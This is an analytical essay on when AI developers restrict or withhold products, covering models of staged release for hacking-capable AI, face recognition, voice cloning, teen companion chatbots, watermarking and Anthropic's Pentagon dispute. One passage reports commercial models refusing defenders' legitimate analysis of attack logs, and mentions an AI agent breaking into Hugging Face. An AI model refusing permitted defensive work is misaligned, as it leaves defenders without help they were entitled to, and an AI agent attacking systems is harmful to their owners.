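Howard worried that withholding GPT-2 would delay the wrong people. In 2026, Commey turned this worry into a mathematical model in which a laboratory has a system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory restricts access, skilled attackers may steal the system, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign substitute. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has fewer of these options.

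Commey gives each group a yearly rate, λ, at which its members obtain a substitute. The chance that a member has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. He assumes a rate of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Immediate release would raise everyone's chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λt), which is the chance that the person would otherwise still be waiting.

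| Time since the decision | Attackers with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Release adds for attackers | Release adds for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 62 points | 70 points |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 39 points | 50 points |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 15 points | 25 points |

After one year, release raises the chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points for skilled attackers and by 50 for defenders, so restriction holds defenders back more than attackers. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. Commey chose the rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

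Even if the rates are right, the result doesn't show that release is better. Suppose each percentage point lets skilled attackers do another $1 million of damage and lets defenders prevent $1 million. Release then looks $11 million better after a year. But release also adds nearly 100 points for opportunists, who would never steal a model or train their own and who start with almost no chance of getting a substitute. If each of those points leads to only $200,000 of damage, opportunists add $20 million and release comes out $9 million worse.

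Attackers may also get more use out of the same AI system than defenders do. In Commey's model, release means publishing the system's parameters for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic can still withdraw Fable 5.

Commey compared permanent restriction, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with hardly any safeguards under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and immediate publication with hardly any safeguards in 7%. These figures depend heavily on which assumptions he tried, so they are not probabilities. For example, permanent restriction did best in 8% of cases when he used narrow ranges and 32% when he used wide ones. Neither a developer nor its critics can therefore use the model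 to prove whether the developer's choice is right.

### When a head start works

Giving defenders a model early helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. In Commey's model the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years.

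Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, so a typical defender needs about five months. With the attackers' rate (λ) at 0.95, a head start of 63 days, the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, succeeds 33% of the time. Six months raises the chance to 60% and a year to 70%. Waiting longer than a year barely helps, because some attackers will always finish before defenders do, and the chance never exceeds 72%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), a year gives only an 11% chance. A developer may therefore do more good by helping defenders install fixes than by lengthening the delay.

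Glasswing's experience supports this. In April, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, as expected so soon after discovery. By June, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and fixing them. A list of 10,000 flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them, and anyone who stole the list could use it to attack systems that were still unpatched.

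The head start was longer than the 63 days, because Fable 5's safeguards kept the hacking ability from the public after June. How long it lasted depended on rivals. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, though it restricted the model's most advanced hacking tools at first. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best downloadable models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that held for Mythos Preview, a model with equal hacking ability would have become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026.

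A leak can also end a head start early. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on computers it controlled, planning to publish the parameters later. The parameters leaked after 12 days, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Each additional partner that receives a model's parameters is another possible source of a leak. Anthropic avoids much of this risk by letting its partners use Mythos without giving them a copy.

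Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on their own computers. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models, but advised defenders to have a vetted model of their own ready.

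### Who chooses the users

Limited release also gives the developer power over other organisations. Anthropic's 11 launch partners were all based in the United States. In mid-April the company planned to give British banks access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait until about the start of June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added that month. A bank outside the programme couldn't tell whether its competitors were scanning their systems with a better tool.

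The developer still has power over its partners after it has chosen them. A partner that comes to depend on the model may hesitate to criticise the company that supplies it. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. It says that it uses the data only for safety and logs every time a person looks at it, but the traffic may include descriptions of unrepaired flaws in the partner's own systems. Commey lists surveillance, unfair refusals, sudden withdrawal and political capture among the risks of restricted access that his model doesn't represent separately.

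Releasing a model to selected users also benefits people without access to it. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer. For most of the organisations added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners first is sensible if only a few hundred can have the model, but it doesn't help protect software that only one hospital or one town uses. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, whereas about 200 organisations had Mythos in June.

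In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply. Letting them apply is fairer than making them wait for an invitation, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had gone further, proposing that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would revoke their access. The board would need experts who could decide within days, because a slow decision would use up the early users' head start. The developer would also have to accept users it might not have picked.

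## Products withheld because of harm to society

Companies have also held back ordinary commercial products that could do harm by identifying strangers, imitating voices or making teenagers dependent on a chatbot, rather than by hacking. Enough time has passed to tell whether several of these decisions lasted.

### Face recognition at Google, IBM and Amazon

Face recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers, called a template, and looks for the closest match in a database. It can help a detective identify a suspect or a stalker identify a woman on a train.

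Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built face recognition for phones but withheld it because he worried about misuse. In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud division would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service before working through "important technology and policy questions". It acknowledged that the technology could help disabled people and help find missing people. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such services.

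Google made one exception, a tool that recognised celebrities. Customers had to pass a review to use it, which Amazon did not require for its version, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud launches celebrity recognition service*. Google Cloud shut the tool down in September 2025. Google's rules for its AI glasses, due in shops on 10 December 2026, also forbid apps to identify faces, but Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* found nothing in the developer documentation that would technically stop an app with camera access from doing so.

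The 2018 decision covered only what Google sold to others. The company kept using face recognition to group pictures in Google Photos, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over that feature. Google had no established business selling face recognition to police, so it gave up little by staying out of the cloud market for it.

IBM left the face recognition market on 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that IBM would also stop its research. CNBC reported that the business had never brought in much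 money. IBM also faced a lawsuit, filed that January, over photographs it had collected from Flickr for a face dataset.

DCD's *IBM stops selling general purpose facial recognition tools* asked at the time whether IBM would still sell custom systems. In 2023, journalists revealed that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the platform wasn't general-purpose and didn't support mass surveillance. That may be true, but few people who read the 2020 letter would have expected the contract.

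Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* said that governments should regulate the technology and that a year might give Congress time to act. It did not describe any harm the service had done. Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children kept their access. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the same week that his company didn't sell face recognition to police and would not until there was a national law.

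Critics had been pressing Amazon for two years. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021) reports that researchers had found Rekognition often misjudged the sex of people with darker skin, and that Amazon disputed the finding. Congress passed no law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its halt on police use indefinitely. The ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group that had campaigned for the halt, said the dangers of police use were the same as a year earlier.

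Amazon lost very little money by withholding the service from police. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, the service's best-known police customer, paid about $7 a month for its searches. If 1,000 forces had each paid that, Amazon would have earned $84,000 a year, compared with the roughly $45 billion its cloud division took in during 2020. Large forces would have paid more, but the sums would still have been tiny compared with the harm from bad publicity.

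The halt has proved narrow. When a Justice Department inventory in January 2024 listed an FBI project using Rekognition, Amazon said its halt covered only police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. In December 2025 Amazon's subsidiary Ring began offering face recognition on its home doorbells to let householders label frequent visitors. The camera has to scan everyone who comes to the door, including people who never agreed to it.

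### Facebook's shutdown and Meta's return

In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), then head of AI at Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that Facebook would give up its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, about 640 million people according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. Pesenti cited growing concern in society and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

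Users lost automatic suggestions of whom to tag in a photo. Blind users lost more, because Facebook's spoken photo descriptions, which had named people in about 4% of photos, no longer included their friends' names. Pesenti called this a difficult trade-off, and it is one of the few cases in which a company has described in detail what users would lose through its own restraint.

The announcement didn't mention the lawsuit in Illinois, where state law requires consent before a company collects face templates. Facebook had dropped its tag suggestions in 2019 after the suit, and in early 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. The New York Times reported that the company kept the underlying software, so it could start again without rebuilding everything.

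Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024. Its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) described comparing faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, and letting people who had lost their accounts prove their identity with a video selfie. In tests, face recognition more than doubled the number of fake celebrity advertisements that Meta caught. User reports of such scams fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, though Meta had also introduced other measures. This was consistent with the 2021 statement, in which Pesenti had reserved the right to use face recognition against fraud and for locked accounts.

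Meta's next project is harder to reconcile with that statement. The company had considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban smart glasses but left it out, partly for ethical reasons. In February 2026 the New York Times revealed plans for a feature called NameTag, which would identify people to the wearer. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), an internal memo from May 2025 recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack the feature would be busy elsewhere. Meta replied that it was still thinking through its options and that some products of this kind were already on the market.

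The reply, a version of the argument that a rival will release a substitute anyway, has some basis. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a face search engine, to identify strangers on the Boston subway. But assembling that system took skill. Meta sold about seven million pairs of glasses in 2025, and a built-in feature would give the same kind of ability to people who would never have assembled such a system themselves.

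In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that an app on millions of phones already contained dormant NameTag code. Meta removed most of the code a day later. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, credited public anger for the removal. Their employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had campaigned against the feature. The timing makes it likely that WIRED's report prompted the removal, but Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate* notes that Meta never said whether it did.

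Meta hasn't abandoned the idea. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has described a milder version that would remember only people the wearer asked it to and would keep the data on the wearer's device, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses*. In September, families in Illinois and California sued Meta over the alleged use of their photos to develop NameTag. PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) reported that Meta called the suit meritless and said it had made "no final decision" about the feature.

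### What Clearview AI sold instead

In January 2020, the New York Times brought public attention to Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photos from websites and let police search them by face. Larger companies could have done this earlier. The Times later reported that in 2017 a Facebook engineer had shown colleagues a phone, strapped to a hat, that spoke the names of people in the room.

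Clearview AI (2026) says that its database holds more than 70 billion images and that its revenue has grown year after year. The US Army renewed five Clearview licences for a special forces command, calling it the only product that met its needs (Biometric Update, *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations*). Criminal investigators at the US tax agency bought a $63,000 Clearview subscription in March 2026, less than two years after the agency told auditors it had no plans for facial recognition (Biometric Update, *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*).

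The restraint of Google, IBM and Amazon had some effect, though Amazon's halt probably changed little. Police used Rekognition mainly to search their own collections of mugshots, and older suppliers such as NEC and Idemia already sold software for that. Google and Facebook could have built something closer to Clearview's product, with far more photos and users. If either had offered it to the public, anyone with a phone could have identified a stranger. Clearview, by contrast, sells to government agencies, partly because a 2022 settlement with the ACLU bars it from selling its database to most private buyers in the United States.

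Clearview's supporters would add that the larger companies' restraint also harmed people. Investigators have used Clearview's software to identify abused children whom they could not find any other way. Nobody has published a count of such cases to compare with the wrongful arrests and lost privacy.

Size helps to explain who sold face recognition and who held it back, because a company can lose only what it has, and a large one has other businesses at risk. When Clearview settled an Illinois class action, it couldn't afford to pay in cash, so it gave the victims a 23% stake worth about $52 million, which valued the whole company at about $225 million. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its old face recognition system, more than six times what Clearview was worth.

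### Voice cloning

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a speaker's style from a two-second recording. Meta published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and its code, citing "the potential risks of misuse". This was an exception, as Meta gave away many of its other AI models at the time.

A year later, Microsoft described VALL-E 2 as the first system to match human speech in tests on two standard sets of recordings. It warned that people could use the model to impersonate a speaker or fool a bank's voice check, and said it had no plans to build the model into a product. Yet Microsoft was already selling a service called personal voice, which copied a customer's voice from about a minute of speech. Buyers needed Microsoft's approval and a recording of the speaker's consent. By withholding VALL-E 2, Microsoft therefore gave up an improvement in quality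 and the freedom to sell to anyone.

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. In March 2024 it revealed that the model could also copy anyone's voice from a 15-second sample. It gave only about ten developers access to this feature and required them to get the speaker's consent. OpenAI cited that year's elections as a concern and urged banks to stop using voice recognition to verify customers. One of the testers, a hospital group in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Patients elsewhere had to wait for access or use another company's tool.

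ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make copies of celebrities' voices read out racist abuse. The company then limited cloning to paying customers. A year later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he used ElevenLabs, and that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four of them, including ElevenLabs, did little more than ask users to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice.

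ElevenLabs said its revenue was running at $330 million a year by the end of 2025. That is a generous upper limit on what Voice Engine might have earned, since much of ElevenLabs' business doesn't involve copying strangers' voices. It equals about 2.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so OpenAI could easily afford to wait.

Withholding Voicebox couldn't prevent the New Hampshire calls, because ElevenLabs was already selling a substitute. But ElevenLabs runs its model on its own computers, so it could trace the recording and suspend the account. If Meta had published Voicebox, an impostor could have run it at home without leaving any such record. The availability of a paid substitute was therefore a better argument for selling a voice cloner that requires an account than for giving one away.

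All three companies later offered some of what they had held back. Within six months, Meta released an online demonstration of a successor called Audiobox, which made users read a prompt aloud so that they couldn't upload somebody else's voice. By early 2026, OpenAI was offering custom voices to approved business customers who supplied a recording of the speaker's consent. Both companies appear to have used the delay for its proper purpose, to build safeguards.

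In August 2025, Microsoft researchers published VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download and that could copy a voice from a short sample. Within about two weeks they took the code down, saying that people had used it in unintended ways. Users had already made copies, which stayed online.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters that remember them and answer with affection. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer founded it after Google refused to release their chatbot. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of intimate conversation with one of its characters. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later filed their own suits.

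On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and later lower that limit. In its statement the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits, and conceded that open-ended chat might affect teenagers badly "even when content controls work perfectly". The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors.

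Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users. Press reports put its revenue at about $50 million a year. If teenagers' share of revenue matched their share of users, the ban would cost at most $5 million a year, and probably less because few teenagers pay. The company may lose more in the long run, since a 16-year-old today could become an adult subscriber in two years. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that he expected some teenage users to leave.

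Teenagers could move to other companion apps or to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. A teenager who switches to another app is no safer. The company phased the chats out because some teenagers may find it painful to lose a character they have talked to every day. The ban does the most good if other apps are less absorbing, or if a few weeks without the chats is enough to break the habit, but nobody has published evidence on either point.

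In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several of the families. Google had become a defendant because of its later deal with the start-up.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI at first took the opposite approach. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI did not launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026 as planned. A spokesperson blamed other priorities, such as making the chatbot more intelligent, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

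Later in March the company shelved the feature indefinitely, this time saying it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that staff feared unhealthy attachments and the exposure of minors, while investors thought the business too small to justify the risk. OpenAI was also having trouble training its models for the feature, because it had taught them to avoid such conversations. The adult mode is therefore only partly an example of a company withholding a working product.

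OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' suicides. It had also seen what happened to xAI, whose chatbot Grok has a "spicy" mode. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* recounts how Grok's users flooded the social network X with images that undressed real people, some of them children, and how several places banned Grok. The existence of a substitute is usually a reason to release a product, but in this case the rival's experience showed OpenAI what might happen if it did.

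Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed the plan internally. OpenAI later fired her, saying that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She denies it, and OpenAI says her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Whatever the truth, colleagues who saw her lose her job and then saw the company adopt her position had little reason to think that being right would protect them.

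ChatGPT's option for adult content still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adults who wanted it are going without something harmless to most of them, though they can get such content elsewhere.

### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI has also withheld a product that would mostly have protected people. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT, that it was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, and that it had been ready for about a year.

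The tool relied on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had described one way to make such a pattern. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and normally picks one at random. Aaronson's method uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the word with the highest r^(1/p).

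Suppose the candidates are "large", with a probability of 60% and an r of 0.5, and "big", with 40% and 0.7. The results are 0.32 and 0.41, so the model writes "big". Over many sentences each word still appears as often as it would have anyway, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have a high r, which anyone with the key can check. The detector gives each word a score of −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 in ordinary text. If the model always had two equally likely candidates, its text would average 1.5. A 200-word passage would then score about 300 instead of 200, and chance alone would rarely add more than 30.

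OpenAI gave two fair reasons for waiting. People could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and the tool might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a language that isn't their own. The Journal also found a commercial reason. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly a third said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. In a separate survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one, but those who would gain most, such as teachers, weren't the customers who might leave.

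Google accepted the risk of losing users and put a text watermark called SynthID into its Gemini chatbot. In October 2024 it reported in the journal Nature that users had rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally across nearly 20 million responses. It also published the code. The ratings show that a watermark needn't make the writing worse, but they don't settle OpenAI's worry about losing users, because a student who wants to cheat would leave on learning of the watermark, however good the answers were.

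### How long restraint lasted

| Product held back | Substitute on sale | Lawsuit or public pressure beforehand | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face recognition service, 2018 | Yes | Campaigns, mainly against Amazon | Still no general service; banned on its glasses in 2026 |
| IBM's face recognition, 2020 | Yes | Both | Custom government contract by 2023 |
| Amazon's face recognition for police, 2020 | Yes | Public pressure | Extended indefinitely in 2021; face recognition on doorbells in 2025 |
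| Facebook's face recognition, 2021 | Partly | Both | Narrow return in 2024; NameTag built but not launched |
| Meta's Voicebox, 2023 | Yes | Neither | Restricted demonstration of a successor within 6 months |
| Microsoft's VALL-E 2, 2024 | Yes | Neither | Similar model published after 14 months, then withdrawn |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, 2024 | Yes | Neither | Custom voices for approved customers within 2 years |
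| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | Yes | Both | Took effect on schedule |
| OpenAI's adult mode, 2026 | Yes | Both | No launch date by September 2026 |

Substitutes were at least partly available in all nine cases, so they don't make restraint impossible. But because every case had them, the table can't show how much longer restraint would last without them. Cost seems to matter more. Google and Amazon have kept to decisions that cost them almost nothing, whereas Meta began to reconsider once face recognition could help it sell glasses.

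Companies held back the three voice cloners without facing a lawsuit or campaign, and all three led to some kind of release within two years. In the other six cases, no company is known to have resumed offering exactly what it gave up, though IBM, Amazon and Meta found related uses that their original wording allowed. Nine cases are too few to prove that pressure makes restraint last. Voice cloning may also be easier to make safe, because a company can ask the speaker for consent but can't get it from everyone who passes a person wearing its glasses. The list omits every product that a company dropped quietly.

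Products that a company offers in some parts of the United States and withholds in others are better evidence of what lawsuits do, because the technology and the competitors are the same in both. Meta closed its Audiobox demonstration to people in Illinois and Texas, and Amazon launched face recognition on Ring doorbells everywhere in the country except Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. Both states have biometric data laws that have cost technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and Portland restricts private use of face recognition.

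## How customers, investors and governments have responded

Anthropic's prospectus describes building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI as a shared responsibility and adds "that the market will reward it". It also calls the returns on safety spending unclear, as Wang and Soni reported. Good sales of a reliable product don't show that the market rewards restraint, because customers pay mainly to protect themselves, not strangers. Cases where a developer publicly gave something up for the sake of outsiders are better evidence. The best documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

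### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law.

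Refusing a use is different from withholding a product. The Pentagon already had the model, in a version called Claude Gov, and the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. A developer that withholds a model loses sales to everybody, whereas Anthropic risked losing one buyer's business and facing any retaliation from that buyer. Its other customers kept the same Claude, so they could approve of the refusal without giving anything up.

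The Pentagon objected that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's executives had suggested that the department call them for permission if it needed an exception. A commander with no wish to spy on anyone could reasonably dislike that arrangement.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a status Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Treasury, the health department and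 several other agencies stopped using Claude within days.

### People who switched apps

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the ban, and some people changed apps in protest. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that US downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. It also estimates that ChatGPT uninstalls on 28 February were almost four times the previous day's (Lee, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

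The effect on OpenAI was small. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday, but early the next week the number was only about 2% lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so even if Claude had doubled its mobile audience by taking users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

Large numbers of new sign-ups can also bring in relatively little money. If seven million people joined in a week and 5% of them kept a $20 monthly subscription for a year, they would pay $84 million. Anthropic's head of public sector sales expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year from Pentagon contracts alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

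It isn't clear that the new users were rewarding restraint, either. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted red lines from OpenAI similar to Anthropic's. It also reported that people cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump group as a reason to leave ChatGPT, so some of them were probably taking sides in politics. Claude had also been climbing Apple's US app store ranking before the ban, from 124th on 28 January to roughly the twenties by 22 February.

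### Businesses that kept buying

Companies had more to fear than app users did, because Hegseth's announcement threatened anyone who sold to the military. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that companies would put "pencils down" on projects using Claude.

Some customers cut back their business with Anthropic, according to its executives' court filings. A financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, and another customer paused a $15 million one. A partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, ending Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in sales. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The executives were asking a judge for urgent help, so they had a reason to make the damage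 sound large, but the individual deals they described are specific enough to take seriously.

Broader figures show no collapse. Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and invoices, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer.

| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
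| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |

Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's threat, which fits the figures. It is harder to say whether they rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, because the company was already growing quickly, as Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) had recorded before the ban. Anthropic's share rose by about 3 points in January, 5 in February and 6 in March. If March would otherwise have matched February's gain, the dispute added a point to Anthropic's share, but if the monthly gain would otherwise have grown by another two points, to 7, the dispute reduced it by a point.

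The measure has other weaknesses. Ramp's index counts companies but doesn't measure how much each one spends, as The Decoder pointed out. OpenAI complained in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) that its biggest customers don't pay by credit card. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the two developers' revenue, so a few large departures could hurt Anthropic without moving its share. Both developers' shares also jumped about 7 points in May, which may mean Ramp changed how it counts. Above all, a judge blocked the ban on 26 March, so customers spent only four weeks under an order that might have forced them to choose between Claude and the Pentagon.

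Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI visibly lost business after models went offline or were cancelled. In June, Anthropic's two newest models were offline for about two weeks, yet its share rose by 1.4 points while OpenAI's stayed flat, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, and in October businesses' spending on its models grew by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. But both companies kept selling their other models, and a large customer that wants to leave has to test a replacement and rebuild its software first, which can take longer than a month.

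### What share prices can show

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a share price when it announced limits on Mythos, Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic listed on 19 November, and OpenAI was still private. Until then, investors put a value on Anthropic only when it raised money or somebody leaked the terms of a deal. The company was worth around $380 billion when it held back Mythos in April, according to Nolan. By 9 June it was worth $965 billion, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook.

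Rao had told the court that the government's actions could reduce investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. The valuation instead rose two and a half times while the dispute was unresolved and Mythos was not on general sale. But sales surged in the same months, which is enough to explain the rise. Investors may have valued the company more or less highly because of its caution, but a valuation that changes every few months can't show which.

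The listing gave Anthropic's shares a daily market price for the first time. They sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a gain of 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised the same day to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. The gain is weak evidence that investors were rewarding that promise, because Anthropic and its bankers had set the $83 price the evening before and the gain mostly reflects how far they had underestimated demand.

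A fall later that month is just as hard to interpret. In early trading on the day Axios published staff warnings about unreleased models, the shares dropped below $83 for the first time, IBTimes UK noted. Investors may have reacted to the warnings, but technology shares had been falling since early October. Even if the warnings caused the drop, it would show that investors dislike restraint only if they feared a pause, rather than an accident or new regulation.

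Economists deal with this problem through an event study, which estimates what a share would have done without the news:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, both estimated from earlier trading. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market falls 2%. The share should fall 3%, so if it falls 5%, its abnormal return is −2%.

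One such result still proves little. If abnormal returns typically vary by 4 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons, a real 2% penalty for restraint would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Averaging over 16 separate announcements would cut the typical error to 1 point (4 ÷ √16), half the size of the effect. By early December, Anthropic's shares had been trading for barely two weeks, which is too short even to estimate their β well.

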